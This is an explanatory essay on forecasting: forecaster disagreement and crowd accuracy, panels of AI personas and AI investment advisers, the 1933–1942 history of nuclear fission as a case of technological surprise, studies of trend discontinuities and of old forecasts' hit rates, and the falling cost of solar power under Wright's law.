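The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson think this excuses people too easily. Their paper *Are Disagreements Honest?* argues that versions of Aumann's result survive when its assumptions are relaxed, for example when people make reasoning mistakes and know that they do. That leaves differing priors as the main excuse. But if Anna is an optimist because of her temperament or teachers, she has no reason to think those accidents brought her closer to the truth than Ben's brought him.

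Cowen and Hanson attribute disagreement to most people's belief that they reason better than those who disagree with them. These people cannot all be right, and they criticize this kind of self-favouring belief in others. Cowen and Hanson therefore call typical disagreements dishonest, meaning that people break standards of reasoning they claim to hold, not that they lie.

Their argument applies only to people who know that they disagree. A post on Hanson's blog, *Disagreement on Inflation*, therefore calls disagreement about inflation unproblematic, because people rarely discuss their inflation expectations. This excuses most households but not professional forecasters, since Consensus Economics prints each firm's forecast next to its rivals'.

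Some forecasters have good grounds for trusting their own judgment over other people's. Given their scored records, the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters had no obligation to move their estimates halfway toward an untrained volunteer's. Few economists whose forecasts consistently lean toward optimism or pessimism have comparable evidence that this makes them more accurate. Cowen and Hanson's criticism of unwarranted self-trust probably applies to many of them.

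If every forecaster moved towards the consensus before publishing, the published numbers would be nearly identical, and readers could not see what each person had thought independently. Even a forecaster who should privately move towards the consensus may still help a panel by reporting her own estimate first.

### What disagreement leaves out

The spread between forecasts, which readers of a survey often treat as a measure of how uncertain the future is, can understate forecasters' own uncertainty. In *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (1987), Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros compared the two using an American survey, begun in 1968, that asked forecasters for a single number and also for the probability that output growth and inflation would fall in each of several ranges. The spread between the single numbers tended to be smaller than the typical width of the forecasters'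 own probability distributions.

The exact relationship is the law of total variance. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Combine the forecasters' probability distributions into one, giving each equal weight. Then

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.

The variance of a combined forecast is the average of the forecasters' own variances, which measures their uncertainty, plus the variance of their means, which measures their disagreement. Suppose three economists expect growth of 1%, 2% and 3%, each with a standard deviation of one point. Their average variance is 1 and the variance of their means is 0.67, so the total is 1.67. Another three economists all expect 2%, each with a standard deviation of about 1.29 points. Their disagreement is zero, but their total variance is also 1.67. A newspaper that printed only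 the central forecasts would make the first panel look divided and the second unanimous, even though the two combined forecasts are equally spread out.

Disagreement among forecasters doesn't capture the risk of shocks that nobody can foresee and that affect everyone's forecast alike. Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng made this point formally in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* (2010). If all forecasters ignore the chance of a pandemic next year, their forecasts may be close together and all far from the outcome. Uncertainty about technology can also be split into disagreement and shared uncertainty, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey begun in 2025, has measured this split for forecasts about AI.

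### Why an average can beat its members

Forecaster disagreement also appears in a formula for the accuracy of a panel's average. Call the forecasts *f*, their average *m* and the outcome *t*. Each forecaster's error, *f* − *t*, is the sum of (*f* − *m*) and (*m* − *t*). When these are squared and averaged over the panel, the cross terms cancel, because the gaps between the forecasts and their own average add up to zero. What remains is

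(*m* − *t*)² = average of (*f* − *t*)² − average of (*f* − *m*)².

The squared error of a crowd's average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their diversity, which is their average squared distance from the crowd's average. The social scientist Scott Page popularized this as the diversity prediction theorem. Suppose three people forecast that an invention will arrive in 2030, 2040 and 2056, which averages to 2042, and it arrives in 2033. The average individual squared error is about 196 and the diversity is about 115, so the crowd's squared error is 81.

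| Forecast | Squared gap from the outcome, 2033 | Squared gap from the average, 2042 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 9 | 144 |
| 2040 | 49 | 4 |
| 2056 | 529 | 196 |
| Average | 195.7 | 114.7 |

The crowd error is 195.7 − 114.7 = 81, which is the square of the average forecast's nine-year miss. The average forecast's squared error is never larger than the mean squared error of the individual forecasts, and it is smaller whenever the forecasts differ. Individual forecasts can still be more accurate than the average. Here, the person who said 2030 missed by three years, and the one who said 2040 missed by seven.

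The identity is arithmetic and holds for any set of numbers, so it does not prove that diverse groups forecast better, though people sometimes cite it as proof. If the person who said 2056 had said 2086, diversity would have risen from 114.7 to 594.7. But the average individual error would have risen by more, to 955.7, and the average forecast would have missed by 19 years instead of nine. More disagreement improves the average forecast only if individual error rises by less than diversity does.

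Averaging forecasts is most likely to reduce error when forecasters make different mistakes. *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a long review of the field, recommends combining forecasts from diverse methods to avoid highly correlated errors. Suppose that 26 forecasters, the average number in Patton and Timmermann's survey, each make errors of the same typical size that average out to zero over time. If their errors are independent, the typical error of the panel's average is about 20% of one member's. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 72%, and no number of additional similar forecasters could bring it below 71%.

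### Whether agreement means accuracy

Agreement between forecasters is strong evidence when they rely on different information. If Anna and Ben had both seen bad readings on their different indicators, each would have said 50%, but the two readings together would have justified 80%. If both had seen the same bad reading on one indicator, each would still have said 50%, and 50% would have been correct. Someone who hears only the two forecasts can't tell which case it is.

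*Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) describes an experiment with AI forecasters that is an extreme case of shared information. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, played 2,368 personas, each based on a short description of an imaginary economics expert. As each persona, it answered 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, from 2013 to 2025. Every persona received the same recent data and central bank statement.

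The AI personas' forecasts were almost identical to one another. For inflation in the following year, their typical standard deviation was 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.24 among the human forecasters. The two panels were about equally accurate. In the rounds up to 2023, the median AI forecast missed by 0.95 points on average and the median human forecast by 1.00. Both panels' spreads understated their errors, but the AI panel's did so by much more. Its average miss was more than 20 times its spread, compared with about four times for the human panel.

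GPT-4o may have memorised some of the outcomes it was forecasting from its training data. Its accuracy was broadly similar to the human panel's in the six rounds after its training ended, though six rounds are few. Removing the persona descriptions made no measurable difference to its accuracy. The selection of personas probably also removed some variety, because Iadisernia and Camassa discarded any description that mentioned optimism or scepticism and kept only neutral ones. Still, the model's 2,368 answers were nearly identical, so together they provide little more information than one answer would.

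Agreement can also look informative simply because some questions are easier than others. *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) tested this on seven AI advisers from an investment platform, all running on Google's Gemini models with different instructions. They forecast the returns of 232 assets, mostly shares, over about three months, in four rounds between April and July 2026. Ramdowar sorted the 928 results by how much the advisers had disagreed and compared their average forecast with a baseline that always predicted no change in price. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

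| Disagreement among the advisers | Advisers' error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Second quarter | 13.14 | 13.09 |
| Third quarter | 16.10 | 15.81 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 |

The advisers' error, in the middle column, doubles from the top row to the bottom, but the no-change baseline, which uses no advice, shows the same increase. The doubling therefore doesn't show that agreement is a useful sign of accuracy. The advisers agreed about assets with steady prices, which anyone could forecast fairly well, and disagreed about volatile ones. Choosing the quarter of assets with the steadiest past prices gave a lower average error (7.97 points) than choosing the quarter with the most agreement, although that advantage disappeared when Ramdowar left out the April round.

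The test had limited power to detect skill because the advisers usually predicted small changes, and such forecasts always have nearly the same error as the no-change baseline. It also covered only one platform and four overlapping periods. Ramdowar founded the company that develops the platform, though the result does not reflect well on it.

Agreement about direction was no more reliable. When at least six of the seven advisers agreed whether a price would rise, fall or stay flat, their average forecast got the direction right 53% of the time, compared with 44% when fewer agreed. That gap disappeared when Ramdowar scored the majority vote instead of the average, with figures of 53% and 54%.

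## Nuclear energy, 1933 to 1942, and how typical such surprises are

In the 1930s, leading physicists disagreed about whether anyone would ever get useful power from the atomic nucleus, and nobody made the most important measurement until 1939. Writers on technology now use the episode as a warning about experts who declare something impossible. Whether it supports that warning depends on what the experts meant and on how often such denials turn out to be right.

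### From "moonshine" to a reactor

Nuclear energy was a grey swan long before it was a technology. Physicists had known since the early twentieth century that atoms hold far more energy than chemical fuels release, and H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, but nobody had a way to get the energy out.

In 1932, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them in the Cambridge laboratory of Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus. On September 11, 1933, Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that breaking up atoms was a very poor source of energy, and that anyone who expected to get power from it was talking "moonshine". Today in Science History reproduces his words as *The Times* reported them the next morning.

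Rutherford was right about the experiments he had in mind. A proton in the Cambridge machine carried up to about half a million electronvolts, a unit of energy used for single particles. When it broke up a lithium nucleus, the reaction released about 17 million, more than thirty times as much. But only about one proton in a hundred million broke up a nucleus, so the reactions released less than a millionth of the energy put into the beam. The newspaper *Reynolds's* had announced that splitting the atom might multiply mankind's electrical power by 160, according to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*. That ratio is roughly right for a slow proton that breaks up a nucleus, but it ignores the energy spent on all the protons that don't.

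According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, Rutherford understood nuclear energy better than anyone and feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace. If he made a mistake, it was generalizing from one kind of projectile to all of them, not underrating the energy.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read the report in *The Times* and found it irritating. By his own later account, he soon thought of a way round the problem. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, and the reaction would keep itself going without a beam.

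Whether a chain reaction grows or dies out then depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. After *n* generations, one neutron has become *k*^*n* neutrons. Over a hundred generations, a million neutrons fall to about 27 if *k* is 0.9, while a single neutron becomes nearly 14,000 if *k* is 1.1. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he did not know which element would work, and his early candidates, beryllium and indium, were both wrong.

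Frédéric Joliot-Curie was more optimistic than Rutherford. He ended his Nobel lecture on December 12, 1935, by predicting that scientists would learn to set off explosive nuclear chain reactions and release enormous amounts of usable energy. He worried that such a reaction might spread through the whole planet, and compared it to the sudden flaring of a star. He and his wife Irène had recently made ordinary elements radioactive, which was a good reason to expect further surprises in nuclear physics. But he didn't say which reaction would work or when.

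The element was uranium, and Enrico Fermi had been splitting its nuclei in Rome since 1934 without realizing it. He fired neutrons at uranium and thought he had made new, heavier elements. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nuclei might instead have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone pursued the idea. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split in two, a process Frisch named fission. Szilard had almost given up by then. That same month, after experiments with indium had failed, he wrote to the Admiralty that his patent was no longer worth keeping, but he withdrew the letter a few weeks later.

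By early 1939, Szilard and Fermi were both in New York. Michael Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020) quotes an account of what happened next from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when someone asked what he meant, he said ten percent. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who was in the room, answered that ten percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it, and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia. Szilard later recalled that Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while he himself thought it was to assume the worst and prepare.

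Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus gives off, which was still unknown. In the spring of 1939, Joliot-Curie's team in Paris and two groups in New York, which included Szilard and Fermi, found that each split released about two or more. A chain reaction now looked possible, but experts still disagreed about whether a bomb was. Niels Bohr had realized that slow neutrons split only a rare form of uranium, and he doubted that any country could separate enough of it.

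Fermi's group then built and measured test piles of uranium and graphite. The first results, in 1941, implied that even an infinitely large pile of that design would have a *k* of only about 0.87. Purer materials and better arrangements raised the figure above 1 by the summer of 1942. Fermi ran the first reactor on December 2, 1942, in a squash court at the University of Chicago. This was nine years after Rutherford's speech and less than four years after Fermi's estimate of ten percent.

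### What Ord and Yudkowsky take from it

Ord, writing about risks that could destroy humanity, uses Rutherford and Fermi to argue that experts' denials offer little protection. He says that when eminent scientists confidently dismiss a technology, people should be sceptical of it but not "bet our lives against it". His other main example is flight. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years, and the two flew in 1903.

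Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had used the same cases in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He focuses on the gap between what insiders and everyone else know. Three months before the Chicago pile ran, Fermi knew how to build it, while a physicist outside the project might still have thought it was fifty years away. Most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Yudkowsky expects artificial general intelligence to arrive the same way, with no earlier sign that everybody accepts.

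The record of *k* supports his claim about insiders. Fermi's group, like the butcher, could watch *k* approach 1, but anyone who judged progress by the power produced would, like the turkey, have seen nothing until the day the reactor ran.

Aird's argument about outsiders is weaker. He points out that the wartime project was exceptionally secret, so that even Harry Truman did not hear of it until he became president. It is therefore a poor model for technologies developed in the open. Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons programmes, and Soviet leaders knew about the German and American ones. Aird had found no evidence about what people outside these programmes expected, but there is some. In May 1940, *The New York Times* ran a front-page story about the power that uranium might yield, and in 1944 a science-fiction magazine described a uranium bomb closely enough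 to bring security agents to its editor's office. An attentive newspaper reader could have known in 1945 that such a weapon was conceivable, but was surprised by when it arrived.

### Aird's objections and the replies

Aird agrees with most of Ord's conclusions but thinks these cases are weak evidence for them. Ord acknowledges in a footnote that Rutherford's dismissal annoyed Szilard into looking for a counterexample. Aird finds it less damning that the idea came so soon afterwards, because the forecast helped prompt it.

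A commenter on the post replied that this strengthens the case that technology is unpredictable, because Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his remark would set off such a discovery. The commenter has the better argument. Rutherford's influence on Szilard also mattered less than the anecdote suggests, because Hahn and Strassmann, not Szilard, discovered fission, and they did so for reasons unconnected with the Leicester speech. Without fission, Szilard's patent would still have lacked the reaction it needed to work.

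Rutherford may also have been hiding what he thought. The historian John Jenkin argues that he was well aware a weapon might be possible and spoke dismissively on purpose. Ord says that the lesson would be unchanged, since the public assertion still deserved no trust. Aird would limit the lesson to cases where an expert has a motive to discourage interest. That seems right, but it doesn't help the public much, because outsiders usually can't tell whether an expert has such a motive.

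Fermi's case turns on the number. If he gave a chain reaction a 10% chance, Aird says, he may simply have been well calibrated, and this was the one time in ten. Nobody could tell without a larger and fairer sample of Fermi's predictions. Two replies to this are worth separating:

- **Communication.** An expert who says "remote" and means 10% misleads listeners about as badly as one who gets the odds wrong. Aird agrees that the phrase was a failure, but notes that it has a cheap remedy, which is to ask for a number, as happened here.
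- **Ignorance.** Four years before he ran a reactor, Fermi thought that a chain reaction probably could not happen. Whether he said 10% or 0.001%, he lacked most of the information he needed, and this is what makes new technology hard to forecast.

The second reply is right about the difficulty, but the two numbers are not interchangeable. If Fermi had said 0.001%, the outcome would have been strong evidence against his judgment, and ignoring the danger would have looked reasonable. At 10%, it made sense for him to spend a few weeks measuring neutrons, as he did.

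Wilbur Wright's fifty-year prediction is even weaker evidence. He recounted it in a 1908 speech, after he had become famous for proving it wrong. Aird suggests that he may have embellished the story, misremembered it, or been venting his frustration on a bad day. Even if he meant it, he said it to his brother and did not publish it.

### Stories chosen because they are striking

Aird's most important objection is about how these examples were chosen. Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wanted to make similar points, and they drew on the same small set of stories. Someone who looks for experts' blunders will find some however good experts are, so a few examples are almost no evidence of how often experts are wrong. Suppose experts have dismissed 1,000 technologies and were right about 99% of them. That still leaves ten failures, more than enough for a chapter. If they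 were right only 1% of the time, there would be 990 failures, and the chapter might look just the same.

Another commenter answered this well, pointing out that hand-picked cases are informative if the set they come from is small. If nuclear weapons and aeroplanes are among the hundred most important inventions, then at least 2% of those inventions took nearly everyone by surprise, which is a lot for somebody worried about a catastrophe. Aird agreed but noted that this applies only to the most important technologies, while Ord and Yudkowsky sometimes write as if they meant technology in general.

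Another commenter suspected that critics can find an excuse for almost any failed prediction, such as that the expert was joking, was misquoted or was speaking privately. The average prediction of the twentieth century would probably look no more serious than Rutherford's if anyone examined it as closely. This worry is fair, and it is a reason to count cases instead of arguing over four anecdotes.

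### Counting sudden jumps

One way to count such surprises is to use records of performance instead of quotations. AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI, began collecting histories of measurable progress, such as the height of the tallest building, and looking for sudden jumps. The researchers wanted to know whether AI might also improve abruptly. They extended each past trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, measured how far ahead of it each new record was in years of progress at the old rate, and called anything over ten years a discontinuity.

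*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports, for example, that over about a thousand years explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 times the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. If the earlier growth was exponential, power doubled twice in those thousand years, and the eleven or so further doublings needed to reach 4,500 would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts used more detailed data and estimated the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. A straight line through the same two round numbers would give three million years, so the size of a discontinuity depends heavily on the curve researchers choose.

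By 2020 the project had examined 38 trends. It found ten events that each put some measure more than a century ahead of its earlier trend and that, in Katja Grace's judgment, clearly broke from that trend. The table lists eight of them, and the other two are the Pyramid of Djoser and the George Washington Bridge.

| Year | Event | Record | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
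| 1858 | Steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
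| 1987 | The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Warmest known superconductor | 140 |

Five more events produced clear jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 departed from trends that were too noisy or short for anyone to be sure. Thirty-two percent of the trends had at least one large, clear jump, and such jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in the average trend.

AI Impacts chose trends that it thought might contain jumps, so these percentages are not estimates for technology in general. It calls its results a loose upper bound. It also offered between $50 and $500 for each good example, Discover reported. Even so, many famous inventions did not count as jumps. Penicillin produced no visible break in American deaths from syphilis, and chess programs improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for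 the same blast.

A break in a trend also need not be a surprise. The *Great Eastern*, by far the largest ship built up to that time, was built because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel wanted it. Warships had also been growing faster than exponentially in size, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend.

Aeroplanes are a more instructive example. In 1903 the Wrights' machine could travel about as fast as the record ocean liner of 1909, but it could not cross an ocean. Planes became faster every year without affecting the Atlantic speed record. When their range finally reached about 1,600 miles, in 1919, the record roughly quadrupled because it reflected all those years of improvement at once. Grace argues that an observer could have predicted the missile's jump in the same way. A ballistic missile has to fly extremely fast to travel that far, so rockets were bound to break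 the speed record by a wide margin once they had the range.

Nuclear energy had the same structure, with *k* in the place of range. In such cases, steady progress in one quantity produces nothing visible until it passes a threshold. A forecaster who knows which quantity to follow might see the jump coming, but nobody could follow the right one for nuclear energy before 1939, because nobody knew that uranium splits.

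Grace also noticed that a discontinuity often marks the start of faster progress. In 15 of the trends the rate of improvement changed sharply, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and after the 1987 discovery it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it is confirmed, forecasters should not assume after a surprise that the old rate will return.

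### How old predictions turned out

The other way to count is to check every prediction in a long list of old ones. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, did this for predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Technical expertise helped at most a little, and expertise in the particular field did not help at all. Predictions that things would stay as they were did about as well as predictions of change, which suggests that Rutherford's kind of error was no more typical than the newspaper's.

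In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published the most famous list, 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the year 2000. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) describes how a panel later rated them, and *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) explains the scoring. Eight experts independently marked each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. About 45% passed. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, a case where forecasters expected too much from nuclear technology.

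Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, for which they would offer even money, give or take a factor of five. Those odds correspond to probabilities of about 17% to 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave the items on the main list probabilities above 83%. If he is right, they were badly overconfident.

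About 80% of their forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with 50% or less in every other field. Albright suggests that the cost and power of computing equipment were already following steady trends in 1967, which the forecasters could extend. (A steady trend is no help to people who refuse to extend it, as the forecasts of solar power's costs show.)

### Why the hit rates range from 14% to 76%

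Studies of long-range forecasts give very different hit rates, largely because they count different things. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covers forecasts of ten years or more from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from population to spaceflight. Of the 761 forecasts that were clear enough to assess, Mullins's team could establish the outcome of only 435. They counted a forecast as a hit if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span before or after the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would be a hit if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

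By that rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts were hits, or 35%. The rate for technology forecasts alone was 37%. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did about as well as forecasts for ten, but the rule allows longer forecasts a larger error. A 30-year forecast can miss by nine years and still count as a hit. Events came early about as often as they came late, so the reports as a group were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic about timing.

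Mullins also found that forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, and those based on expert opinion only 16%. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, and success rates in the three reports that used quantitative trends ranged from 20% to 68%. With so few reports, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the methods rather than from the forecasters' skill or the difficulty of their subjects.

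Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a much more favourable result. They collected 81 predictions about land warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1. Predictions about sensors, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65, a pattern similar to that in Albright's study.

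Kott and Perconti's test was generous. They counted a technology if anyone in any developed country had a fully tested prototype, was selling it or was using it experimentally, even if it had arrived many years early. They removed the forecasters' caveats, excluded statements that were too vague, and allowed partial credit. When they asked only whether a prediction had pointed to a promising line of research, the score rose to 89%. They contrast their result with an earlier study by Fye and colleagues, which applied the 30% rule to technology forecasts and found that only 14% of those made 11 or more years ahead succeeded.

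Fye's study and Mullins's came from the same research firm and used the same rule, but one found 14% accuracy for long-range technology forecasts and the other found 37%. The choice of documents evidently matters a great deal, so no single figure from this literature can be treated as the accuracy of long-range technology forecasting.

### Predictions too vague to check

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed these studies for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization which had also commissioned Mullins's work. He concluded that they teach very little. Many of the old forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Another was "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, which might mean one universal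 vaccine or just more of the existing vaccines. Mullins found a prediction in the same report that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984. The bazooka had been in service since 1942, so her researchers assumed they were misreading the prediction.

A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. The level was about 370 in 2000 and passed 380 around 2005, which is inside the 30% window.

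Even precisely worded forecasts would have been hard to evaluate. The forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can test their calibration. There is usually no baseline either, such as a poll of ordinary educated people at the time, to show whether a correct forecast was difficult or obvious. Without one, a list of safe predictions will look better than a list of bold ones because more of them come true. Hardly anyone planned to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to care about being right. Muehlhauser thinks almost nobody has yet made long-range forecasts in a way that would let us find out whether accurate ones are possible.

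### The inventions nobody listed

All these hit rates leave out the inventions that the forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their study, and add that it is common in the field. A forecaster in 1930 who listed ten modest improvements to coal-fired power stations might have scored 100% and still missed nuclear energy, which is the kind of error that matters most to anyone worried about black swans.

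Failing to anticipate an abrupt change like this was the error that most concerned a committee of American scientists and engineers whom the Defense Department had asked for advice. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), the committee's report, argues that technology forecasting is valuable for reducing surprise, not for predicting the future accurately. The committee included the atomic bomb among its examples of technological surprise. It wrote that all forecasting draws on historical data to some extent, but that people who rely on such data alone will expect gradual change and miss abrupt change.

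The committee recommended a permanent system in place of occasional reports. The system would keep old forecasts so that people could compare them with events, and would update its forecasts as evidence came in. It would consult young researchers as well as established experts, since young people often invent things. It would also look for the discoveries that a new technology needs, and watch for anomalies and faint early signs. This is sensible advice, though the committee had little evidence that such a system works. Its sponsors had already paid for one, but it had not yet produced enough data to judge.

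Such a system might have helped with nuclear energy, but only late. From 1934, Szilard could have told it to look for an element that gives off more neutrons than it absorbs. Evidence of one appeared in published papers in the spring of 1939, but the leading American and British researchers later stopped publishing on the subject. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed this in 1942 when he looked through foreign journals for reactions to his own work on fission. He concluded that these researchers were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

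## Solar power: costs that fell faster than experts expected

Solar power surprised forecasters even though it became cheaper in small steps over decades, rather than through a sudden discovery like nuclear fission, and anyone could look up the prices. Farmer and Lafond (2015) report in *How predictable is technological progress?* that a watt of photovoltaic capacity (enough panels to produce one watt in full sunlight) cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost $0.82, a fall by a factor of about 2,330. The price fell by about 10% a year on average from 1980 onwards, yet modellers whose work informed climate policy assumed much slower progress after 2010.

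Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how quickly the cost of building solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine modelling teams had produced them. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. These differences compound:

| Annual fall in cost | Where the rate comes from | Cost left after ten years |
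|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | Average projection | 77% |
| 6% | Above every projection | 54% |
| 10% | Long-run trend | 35% |
| 15% | What happened | 20% |

The average projection was almost four times too high by 2020. The teams published their results in 2014, when part of the decline had already happened. Extending the long-run trend would also have produced a projection that was too high, but by about 75%.

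Enthusiasts were also too cautious. Ramez Naam, a writer and investor, had made some of the most optimistic forecasts of the early 2010s. In *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap (2020)*, he admits that solar power by then cost less than half of what he had forecast in 2011. It cost less than a quarter of what the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, had forecast in 2010.

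### Wright's law

In 1936, the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of a product falls by a fixed share each time its cumulative output doubles. Cumulative output means everything made so far, not one year's production. If the first unit costs *c*, the cost after *x* units is

*c* × *x*^(−*b*),

so each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). When *b* is 0.322, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. Ten doublings leave 0.8^10, or 10.7%, of the starting cost, but they require about 1,000 times as much cumulative output. Going from one megawatt to two lowers the cost by the same share as going from 500,000 to a million, which is why young industries can become cheaper so quickly.

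*From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 paper about the cost of rocket launches, puts the fall in solar panel costs between 1975 and 2019 at 20.2% per doubling of capacity. According to *Cost Dynamics of Clean Energy Technologies*, the world's solar capacity grew from 4 megawatts in 1976 to 627,000 in 2019. That is a little over 17 doublings, or about one every two and a half years. A 20% cut every two and a half years is between 8% and 9% a year, close to the observed decline.

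This arithmetic also explains why Wright's law is hard to tell apart from the generalized form of Moore's law, which says that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. As long as output grows exponentially, their predictions are nearly the same. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six such formulas on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). Wright's law predicted best, with Moore's close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one formula made a large error, the other usually made a similar error in the same direction.

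The choice between them matters more for policy. A government can wait for solar power to become cheap if Moore's law is right, but under Wright's law somebody has to buy expensive panels first. It is hard to tell from the data which law is right, because low prices also cause people to buy more. Way and colleagues prefer Wright's law but accept that experience accompanies things that lower costs, such as research and effort, rather than lowering costs directly.

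### How forecast errors grow with time

Farmer and Lafond set out to measure how far a trend line can be trusted, which the line alone does not show. They modeled the natural logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. For solar panels, the drift was −0.10, a fall in cost of roughly 10% a year.

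In a random walk, shocks are permanent. If a silicon shortage makes panels 10% more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year starts from the higher price. Someone who instead fits a straight line through all the past data assumes the price will soon return to it. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially for the near future.

To forecast the cost *τ* years ahead, they take the latest value and add *τ* times the average past yearly change. The variance of the error is then

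*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*),

where *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The *τ* inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate, so ten years of them have ten times the variance of one. It would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The *τ*²/*m* comes from not knowing the drift exactly. A small error in the yearly rate repeats every year, so the resulting error grows in proportion to *τ* and its variance in proportion to *τ*².

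For solar panels, *K* was 0.15 and *m* was 33. The last column of the table gives one standard deviation as a ratio, so 1.72 means that the price could typically be above or below the forecast by a factor of 1.72.

| Years ahead | From future shocks, *τ* | From the uncertain drift, *τ*²/33 | Typical error, as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.0 | 1.72 |
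| 20 | 20 | 12.1 | 2.34 |

Uncertainty about the drift adds little error to short forecasts, but it adds as much as random future changes do when a forecast extends as far ahead as its data go back. A 20-year forecast based on five past changes instead of 33 would typically be off by a factor of 4.5.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, beer, polystyrene and DNA sequencing. Starting from dates in the past, they used only the previous six years of costs to forecast each later year up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because shocks persist, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Adding a parameter for this persistence made the formula fit the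 data.

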